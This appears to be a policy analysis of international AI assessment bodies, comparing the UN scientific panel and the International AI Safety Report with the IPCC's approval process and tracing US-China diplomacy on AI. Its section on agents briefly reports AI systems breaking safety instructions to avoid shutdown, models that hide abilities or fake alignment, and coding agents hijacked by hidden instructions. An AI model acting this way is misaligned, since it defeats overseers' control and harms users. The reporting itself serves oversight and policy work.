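The panel's members count more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and find that few include a way to measure whether they work. They also call a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". This comes close to advice, as does their call for investment in languages.

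**Security and the environment.** The security findings overlap with the findings on safety data and agents, described below. The members also report that AI's use of energy and water is growing, with heavier effects in the global South.

Several governments wanted recommendations as well as findings. In June, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the members' ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

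### Who owns the computing power

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The American lead in models is much smaller. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel's members report both sets of figures without explaining the difference. Chinese developers may get more out of less hardware, or they may have machines that nobody has counted, since the shares cover only known supercomputers. Officials can quote the computing shares to show that China is far behind, or the model counts to show that it is close.

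The United States has an even larger lead in spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle invested roughly $150 billion in 2023, and the Panel gives a projection of $770 billion for 2026, about three times the combined spending in the rest of the world.

Neither country controls the whole supply chain. The UN Panel names three companies that each hold at least 80% of the world market for one step: ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them.

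Private companies produced 91% of the notable models in 2025, so firms often make the decisions about safeguards and release, even where the public sees a contest between governments. Countries outside the contest depend on the suppliers, and the panel's members write that wider access to computing would weaken the "coercive power" of withdrawing that access. They expect national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models.

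### What developers know that others cannot check

Independent bodies test medicines and aircraft, but nothing comparable exists for frontier models. The panel's members conclude that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Developers decide how dangerous a model must be before they restrict its release, and no outsider checks the threshold.

The experts whom the General Assembly appointed to the Panel had to rely largely on what companies chose to publish, as in the report's account of Mythos, a model by the American developer Anthropic. In April 2026 developers and large companies began using such models to find and repair flaws in important software. One model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month,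 compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Developers limited access to these models to selected organisations. The Panel took much of this from Anthropic's own publications and a blog post by Mozilla's engineers.

Better tests would need more access to models. For example, researchers can train a program to judge from a model's internal calculations whether the model is being honest, but only if they can see those calculations. For closed models, the developer decides who can see them.

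If American officials mostly see what American companies choose to share, Chinese officials presumably see less, and the reverse is probably true for Chinese companies. Each government therefore has to estimate the other side's most advanced systems from published claims and whatever its intelligence services can learn, and the UN Panel cannot check either source.

### What nobody can promise about agents

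An AI agent can plan and act towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The members find "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey their instructions. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The members' finding that nobody can prove agents safe is not an estimate of how often agents disobey or how likely a serious loss of control is. Researchers design laboratory tests to provoke particular behaviour, so the results may not show what agents do in ordinary use. The members are firmer that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. They also write that current oversight copes poorly with a model that hides its abilities or only pretends to share its developers' aims.

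Attackers can also take control of agents. When they hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents read, the agents ran harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. Adding a human supervisor does not necessarily help. The members advise using people where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context or raises ethical questions, and note that nobody has turned "human oversight" into something a regulator could measure.

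AI systems are also contributing to AI research. In RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect AI's contributions to speed up progress further. If they are right, a small national lead could grow quickly, which would give rival governments a reason to hurry. The UN Panel warns of a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries, and suggests that coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid it.

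The panel's members say that checking whether an AI system works as intended is an open challenge. This limits what states can guarantee in an agreement. A government could sincerely promise that its companies' AI agents would stay out of a rival's power grid and still be unable to guarantee it, because it depends on what the developers can deliver.

### Gaps in the evidence and the report due in 2027

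The members give seven examples of subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The first three are whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy, what AI will do to jobs, and the danger of chemical or biological misuse by non-state groups. The others are AI's use of energy and materials, the effects of its supply chain, whether governance instruments work, and how effects on individuals add up to effects on society. The list does not include the chance of losing control of agents, although the members say elsewhere that methods for keeping control are underdeveloped.

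Before the first comprehensive report in 2027, the members plan briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and perhaps on AI in law, finance, space and quantum technology. The European Union has asked for others, including one on cybersecurity and one on malicious use by non-state actors. The members say they are ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". The General Assembly left the choice of briefs to the members. If governments begin to assign subjects, they could influence what the Panel studies without changing its findings.

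The General Assembly may also decide in its 82nd session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, whether the Panel continues. The review is scheduled for 2027, more than a year before the members' terms end. Governments could decide the Panel's future within months of reading its first full report.

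## Should governments approve the findings, or should scientists write alone?

Every major IPCC report has a Summary for Policymakers, its most widely read part, which government delegates negotiate and approve sentence by sentence. Governments do not approve the text of either AI report, and people who design AI panels disagree about whether they should. Both sides can find support in the IPCC's record.

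### How the IPCC produces a report

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Under IPCC procedures (2018), member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The outline is only a list of chapter titles and short notes, but governments argue over it because it shapes what the report will cover. Kari De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, records objections to terms as basic as "fossil fuel". Some came from oil producers that wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

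Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but an elected bureau of experts makes the choice. Each of the three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to cut emissions, has its own bureau. The bureau can pick people nobody nominated, and it should aim for at least one author from a developing country in each team.

IPCC authors write a first draft from published research, and they have to describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Other experts normally get eight weeks to comment. The authors then revise the draft and send it to governments and experts for at least another eight weeks, and each government returns a single set of comments. Two to four review editors, who took no part in writing the chapter, help the authors respond to the comments. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts,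 comments and replies, so anyone can look up what a government asked for in writing and how the authors answered.

Meanwhile the heads of the working group prepare the summary. Governments comment on it in writing, then meet, with the authors present, to approve it line by line. The meeting usually takes a week.

The chair opens a sentence for discussion, and delegates ask for changes. The authors explain what the evidence supports and suggest wording consistent with the full report. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, a separate meeting that can last for days. Two delegates lead it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence is approved once nobody asks to speak. When a few governments still object, the session can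 record their dissent in a footnote or, as the objectors usually prefer, in the minutes. Governments can also agree to delete the sentence.

Authors have more power in these sessions than the word "approval" suggests. De Pryck writes that changing a statement without its authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors are less protected against deletions. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

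Governments approve only the summaries line by line. They "accept" the full report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, and its cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but after acceptance they may make only minor edits and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the summary. A change that governments obtain in the summary can therefore lead to a change in the underlying chapter.

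### The case for approval

A government finds it awkward to disown a text that its delegates approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the panel's latest report because they had approved it. Participants generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the UN climate negotiations, so negotiators can argue about what to do instead of whether the planet is warming. According to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the reports carry weight with governments because hundreds of international experts write them and every member state approves them. IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them.

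Approval could have the same effect in AI. If American and Chinese delegates had both approved the Safety Report's finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, neither government could easily dismiss the finding in later talks as the other side's propaganda.

A government can approve a report and still distance itself from the findings. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, then asked for a note in the minutes that this "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all its findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference. But American officials had to put their reservation on record, where other governments could quote it, while a government that dislikes the Safety Report does not have to state its objections.

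Government approval also gives poorer countries a say they would not have if scientists wrote alone, because any member government can object to a sentence, even if none of its scientists worked on the report. Some objections serve national interests, but De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some provide a "reality check" on abstract statements. The IPCC (2024) similarly argues that line-by-line discussion makes the summary as direct and unambiguous as possible.

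In practice, a small group of countries dominates most of the discussion. According to a book chapter on the *politics of approval*, governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. A large delegation can divide up the reading and sit in several contact groups at once, which a one-person delegation cannot do.

### The case for writing alone

Governments that approve a summary are approving findings about themselves. In 2014 they fought over the summary of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions, including a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, had worked. Both mattered to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want them in the summary. Authors complained afterwards that it had become a summary by policymakers instead of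 for them. When delegates from 195 countries spent a week in 2023 on the summary of the IPCC's synthesis report, the only news service with permission to watch published an account of the edits. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from it that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the message.

The United States and China are also the two governments whose approval would matter most in AI. If governments had approved the UN Panel's report line by line, either could have asked for vaguer wording about "developer goodwill" or about each country's share of the world's computing power.

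Critics also expect government approval to weaken the wording. Every government must accept each sentence, so delegates add caveats and general terms until nobody objects. Researchers whom De Pryck cites call some of the results "least-common denominator generalities" and note that the summaries tend not to name the countries or industries responsible for emissions. Authors may also censor themselves beforehand, because they know from the written comments which statements will cause trouble.

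Part of this drift would remain if scientists wrote alone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) repeats the criticism, made of the IPCC, that authors who need consensus tend to concentrate on outcomes they can quantify, and so may play down extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. The UN Panel's members write by broad consensus, so they face this pressure even though no government edits their text. The Safety Report faces less of it, because the Chair can settle a disagreement.

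Another objection applies to AI in particular. IPCC authors can resist a delegation's demands because they have a mature science behind them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, and that AI has no comparably robust discipline to act as a buffer against political interests. If the evidence for a sentence is a handful of studies and a company's own test results, a delegate can more easily argue for softening it, sometimes with good reason.

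### The fight over the IPCC's timetable

Governments must also agree on when each IPCC report comes out, and since early 2024 they have failed to do so for the seventh assessment. Reuters calls the deadlock unprecedented in the IPCC's history. More than 30 European, Latin American and small-island states want the reports before the UN climate talks of November 2028, when governments will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. According to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), Saudi Arabia, China and India are among those that want to wait until 2029.

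At a session in Hangzhou in early 2025, delegates agreed only to keep working on the UN climate report without a firm deadline, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. American officials did not attend. Later that year, delegates again settled for a measure that let the work continue, and both camps said they were defending inclusiveness, particularly for authors and officials from developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

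Government approval gives poorer states a voice, but they disagree about how quickly the IPCC should work, and both sides have a point. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Countries that want more time say some scientists in poorer states struggle to publish new research soon enough to be included, or to take leave from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work. The group of least developed countries is more worried about delay. After a session in Addis Ababa ended without a decision in October 2026, it warned that the reports might come too late to inform the 2028 review, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Zambia suggested meeting the 2028 date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support.

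The Addis Ababa session was the sixth in a row to fail on this question. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended it on 16 October before delegates had approved a budget for 2027, and it was due to resume online from 1 to 3 December. *Holding climate science hostage* (bianet, 2026), an opinion article by someone who has contributed to IPCC reports for more than three decades, accuses several governments of using the consensus rule to hold back the science. The governments that favour 2029 say that a compressed schedule would overburden reviewers and that they want to protect the IPCC's scientific independence.

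This dispute arose because governments have to agree on the schedule of each new assessment, and it does not concern any finding. An AI body could use line-by-line approval and avoid this problem if its founding rules fixed the publication date.

### What people have proposed for AI

In June 2018, France and Canada made an early attempt by announcing an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a name that recalls the IPCC's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) describes its mission as supporting and guiding the responsible adoption of AI, with respect for human rights, inclusion and economic growth. That is closer to policy advice than to scientific assessment. The founders later renamed it the Global Partnership on AI. Two years after the announcement, Erdélyi and Goldsmith still found its structure and mandate largely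 unclear, and it was an open question who would control its reports. One of its working groups later published expert reports, which Ho and colleagues count among the early efforts to build consensus on AI.

Ho and colleagues, a group of 11 that included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, made a more detailed proposal in 2023. Their Commission on Frontier AI would be an intergovernmental body that convened experts to assess subjects such as dangerous capabilities, how AI's benefits are distributed and how regulation affects innovation. Because there was little research to assess, it might also organise workshops and publish research agendas, which is not the main task of either present AI body. Many countries would have seats on its governing bodies, and its working groups would consist mainly of scientists.

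The group left open who should have final say over the text. They wrote that the commission could have governments approve it line by line if legitimacy mattered most, as long as every amendment was consistent with the scientists' report. But they doubted that a body with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively, and suggested that less formal advisory panels, similar to the one Bengio later chaired, might respond faster.

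In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Mustafa Suleyman (a co-founder of DeepMind), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. It would regularly assess the state of AI, its risks and how soon they might arrive. Like the IPCC, it would do no research of its own. Independent experts would lead its assessments. But some of the proposers, including Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies whose models the panel would assess, so it might have needed as much protection from industry as from governments.

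The proposal closest to the present UN Panel came from the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a panel of experts who would serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report, quarterly digests on particular themes, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The General Assembly kept the annual report and the requirement that experts serve in a personal capacity, but did not require quarterly digests.

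In the same year, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended several complementary reports by different contributors, because states have different priorities and expertise, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Under this plan, the UN's report would cover benefits as well as risks, to interest as many states as possible, and would involve policymakers as the IPCC does. The Safety Report would continue alongside it and concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. Governments would therefore have some influence over the UN's report and much less over the Safety Report.

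With two reports, a government that obstructed one would not stop the other. But their conclusions might differ, and each government could then cite the one it prefers. Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it, although he thinks parallel work is usually harmless in other kinds of research.

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, proposes a way of forming scientific consensus that leaves governments out. He separates this from gathering evidence. He considers the Safety Report the best available synthesis of the evidence and wants it to keep that role. But he thinks the field lacks a process in which researchers who disagree argue until they can state what they agree on. He thinks NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, should run one.

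He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to settle a disputed question, and debates with surveys of participants' views before and after. Two test cases would be which evaluations of AI models are reliable enough for a regulator to use and where the law should set its thresholds. A 2023 American executive order, for example, applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and researchers disagree about how well such a figure indicates risk.

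Scientists would control every word of the result. But many of them work for AI companies, which also help to fund the conference, and Bommasani accepts that this could raise doubts about independence. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those used in peer review could address those doubts. Even so, ministers would have no part in choosing the questions or the participants, and could ignore the answer without consequence.

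### Where the Safety Report and the UN Panel stand

| What governments may do | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Agree the outline of each report | Leave it to the Chair | Set the mandate; members plan the report |
| Choose experts | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers, not writers | Appoint the members as a group |
| Influence drafts | Comment in writing | Comment through their nominees | Nothing formal |
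| Settle the final wording | Approve the summary line by line | Nothing; a nominee may record an objection | Nothing; they may question the co-chairs afterwards |
| Set the date | Agree it by consensus | Depends on who commissions the report | Fixed in advance as yearly |

Both AI bodies come close to letting scientists write alone, but governments influence them at different points. Governments have more control over the choice of experts for the UN Panel, and more opportunity to comment on drafts of the Safety Report.

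Because governments do not approve the Safety Report, it can be published quickly and none of them can veto its findings. The interim version took only six months, and the 2026 edition came out without an American nominee. Under the IPCC's procedure, an American delegation could have stayed and contested the summary. But no government has agreed to any sentence in the Safety Report, so a diplomat who quotes it in a negotiation cannot say that the other side has already accepted the point.

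The General Assembly set up the UN Panel on similar terms. The United States could not delay the report by objecting, because the members did not need any government's consent to publish it. The yearly deadline also lets them avoid the IPCC's dispute over dates. Governments could still withhold money from the Panel or decline to renew it.

The UN Panel gave up more than the Safety Report did by forgoing government approval, because the UN's main strength is that every state belongs to it. More than 150 member states have neither a national on the Panel nor a formal chance to comment on a draft, whereas in the IPCC any of them could object to a sentence. Governments also come to the Global Dialogue without an agreed scientific text, so delegates may have to argue about evidence and policy at the same time, which the IPCC's procedure largely avoids.

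### Designs in between

In 2026, governments asked the UN Panel for policy recommendations and extra thematic briefs. The panel's members would still decide the wording, but if governments regularly requested particular subjects, the process would resemble the IPCC's scoping stage.

The IPCC has a lighter procedure for Technical Papers. Authors write these short documents from material already in IPCC reports, often at the request of a UN climate body. Experts and governments review the draft together, and governments then get at least four more weeks for a final review. The IPCC's elected officers act as an editorial board. Footnotes can record government views still missing from the text, but governments do not approve the paper. The Safety Report follows a similar procedure, with the Chair in place of the board. The UN Panel could adopt the procedure for its briefs without a new resolution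 if its members chose to invite comments.

De Pryck describes two changes that researchers have suggested for the IPCC and that are also relevant to the AI bodies. One is to give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down. The other is to handle the most contentious political questions in separate processes that governments do not influence. AI governance already has something like the second arrangement, because the Safety Report can cover subjects that prove too sensitive for a UN body, as long as a government is willing to fund the report.

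Scientists could also publish first and have governments approve the findings afterwards. The UN Panel's members would issue their report on the fixed date. Delegates would then negotiate a short statement of the findings they accept, and the scientists could refuse any wording that departed from the report. The report would already be public if the talks failed, so a single state could not block it as it can block an IPCC summary. A state that rejected a finding would have to do so openly. However, the statement might omit the most uncomfortable findings, and busy officials might read nothing else.

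The Global Dialogue is the obvious place for such talks, but it meets for two days a year at most. The IPCC allows five to seven working days to approve a synthesis summary of five to ten pages and go through the longer report behind it. Governments would need either a longer meeting or a much shorter text.

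## Why the United States rejects the UN panel and China supports it

The United States tried to stop the General Assembly from appointing the UN Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, but only Paraguay voted with it. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday (2026).

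### The vote of 12 February 2026

The American delegate asked for a recorded vote on appointments to the Panel, according to a UN meeting summary (2026). The Assembly often fills posts without a vote, and at the same meeting it appointed two people, one of them American, to a UN inspection unit that way. The delegate registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

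The delegate, Lauren Lovelace, also complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, Newsday reports. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, called the review of the candidates independent, but UN bodies carried it out, so a government that distrusts the UN would hardly be reassured.

The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote because no government asked for one, although some may have had doubts. President Donald Trump's administration was already in office, so a change of government does not explain why the United States let the resolution pass and then opposed the appointments. The list of names was new in February, and the words "as currently constituted" suggest that the membership mattered to the United States. But its complaint that the UN was overreaching applied equally to the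 August resolution.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics whom Russia had nominated. According to the UN summary, Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone. Ukraine supports the Panel itself and joined a statement by the European Union and others welcoming the appointments.

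Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter" and repeated the bloc's demand for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion in AI governance. Britain's delegate supported the Panel but said its members should agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and then publish them.

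### The United States and the Safety Report

Earlier that month, the Trump administration had declined to back the second edition of the Safety Report, although the United States had supported the first. TIME's newsletter *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials and the Business of Pharma* describes the report as "cosigned" by 30 governments and international organisations, but they had only nominated advisers. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

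The administration appears to have given no public reason. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not answer a request for comment. Lovelace's arguments against the UN Panel do not explain the refusal well, because the Safety Report is not a UN project.

The United States more likely left the panel as part of a general retreat from international assessments than because it disliked particular findings. The White House had announced its departure from the IPCC only a month before, and the report's procedure lets a nominee who disagrees with a passage record a dissent. Neither explanation is certain without a statement from the administration.

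### The American case

The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, so the American complaint about regulation is mistaken if taken literally. But the panel's findings could lead to rules through the Global Dialogue and the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, much as IPCC findings helped shape the Paris Agreement. A government that wants no global rules on AI therefore has some reason to object while the scientists are still only describing the evidence.

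The Trump administration does not want such rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But the United States could use the Panel's findings and still refuse a rule at any later stage, so its opposition to rules does not by itself justify opposing the Panel.

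The administration also fears the influence of rival governments. Lovelace said the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has two Chinese members, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and two American members, the academics Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Either Chinese member may find it hard to contradict Beijing in public. Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov raises the same worry about Russia.

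So far the evidence for such influence is weak. Authoritarian governments are unlikely to have asked for the preliminary report's passage on state media and language models. They may have kept other passages out, but outsiders could not tell.

The administration can also argue that it has little to learn from the Panel. Officials can question the American companies that build many of the most capable models, although those companies choose what to share. Washington prefers to deal with Beijing on risks that affect both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries develop almost all the leading models, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger those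 models pose.

The United States still takes part in some international meetings on AI. It sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. The G20 is a much smaller group than the General Assembly, and the United States was hosting it in 2026.

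### The case made by China and developing countries

Most governments have no frontier developer to question and no laboratory that can test a frontier model, so they have to rely on what companies publish or what a richer government tells them. Guterres said the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. At the February meeting, Iran's delegate asked that developing countries be able to benefit from impartial scientific guidance.

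These countries also want a say in which questions the experts study. Most of them have no say in the Safety Report. In the General Assembly, a state with no AI industry has the same vote on the Panel's members as the United States. But states vote on the complete list of members, and governments may not amend the Panel's report, so they have less influence than the phrase "fair inclusion" suggests.

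Many Chinese commentators suspect that American talk of safety serves another purpose. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a view that the United States tries to keep strategic technologies from others once it has them itself. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade". The suspicion is easy to understand given American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and China's absence from the Bletchley Park statement on safety testing. A UN body is harder to dismiss as an exclusively Western group.

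China's argument is mainly about access to technology. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that unequal access to technology could create "new historical injustices", and that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and recommended open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran. At the February vote, China's delegate had also asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

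A scientific panel is poorly suited to capacity-building. Its members can report how far poorer countries lag behind in computing power and which remedies have worked, but they cannot supply chips or train engineers. Their time is also limited, so each brief on capacity-building leaves them less time to examine the dangers of frontier models, including Chinese ones.

Not all governments in the Group of 77 agree with the bloc's position. Paraguay and Tunisia, both members, did not vote for the list. Members that did may care little about China's rivalry with the United States and want the Panel for their own reasons, such as better evidence on jobs or local languages.

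### What each government gains

Washington forced a vote to put its objection on record, so no other government can later claim that the United States accepted the Panel's authority. It gave up little by doing so. Two Americans still serve as members, and American officials can attend the Dialogue and read everything the Panel publishes. The United States does lose some influence, because a government that opposed the appointments will find it harder to ask for a brief on a subject it cares about. The vote also showed how few governments shared the American view.

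China gained standing among developing countries and risked little by supporting the Panel, which can neither inspect Chinese laboratories nor discuss China's armed forces. China may also gain commercially. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, which would give developing countries an alternative to costly Western systems. Chinese developers would benefit if UN discussions made such access a priority.

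Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for AI governance, but China also works outside it. It nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report and is negotiating directly with the United States.

### The direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 but did not hold another for two years. Past attempts at dialogue turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat. When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements.

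Bessent and Chinese officials described the purpose of the talks differently from the start. Bessent wanted best practices that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the talks should make AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

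The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the session. Both also work on trade, so they can exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

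Later that month Xi visited the White House, and the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

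Under both texts, the governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither text limits what a developer may build or release, and neither gives the governments a way to check each other's reports. Other countries do not take part in the dialogue. The dialogue also did not stop Washington from tightening its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met again.

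EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides would also need to agree on a threshold for alerts. If they define a serious incident differently, one may stay silent about an event that the other would have treated as an emergency.

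Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, lists three directions for the November talks. The governments would agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report them. They would also include the views of more countries, which is a version of China's argument for the UN.

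### The Shenzhen summit and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

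Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

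An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz. Bessent's version would cover far more operations but leaves open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even so, Trump and Xi were discussing military AI, which the UN Panel is not allowed to cover.

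The follow-up exchange was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to what Bessent had said he expected. Neither government appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place on the planned day. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

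### Whether either side uses the reports

Neither the September announcements on the dialogue nor press accounts of Bessent's November speech mention the Safety Report or the UN Panel. Guo came closest on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. He replied that China wants to uphold "the UN's role as the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but in that account he did not name the Panel.

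The reports cover some of what the negotiators need to define. Both bodies have written about loss of control, for example, and either text could give officials a first draft definition of a serious incident. American officials would then rely on a body that their government voted against or on a report that it declined to back. They could avoid the embarrassment by borrowing the definitions without naming the source.

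## Can shared findings change what rival states do?

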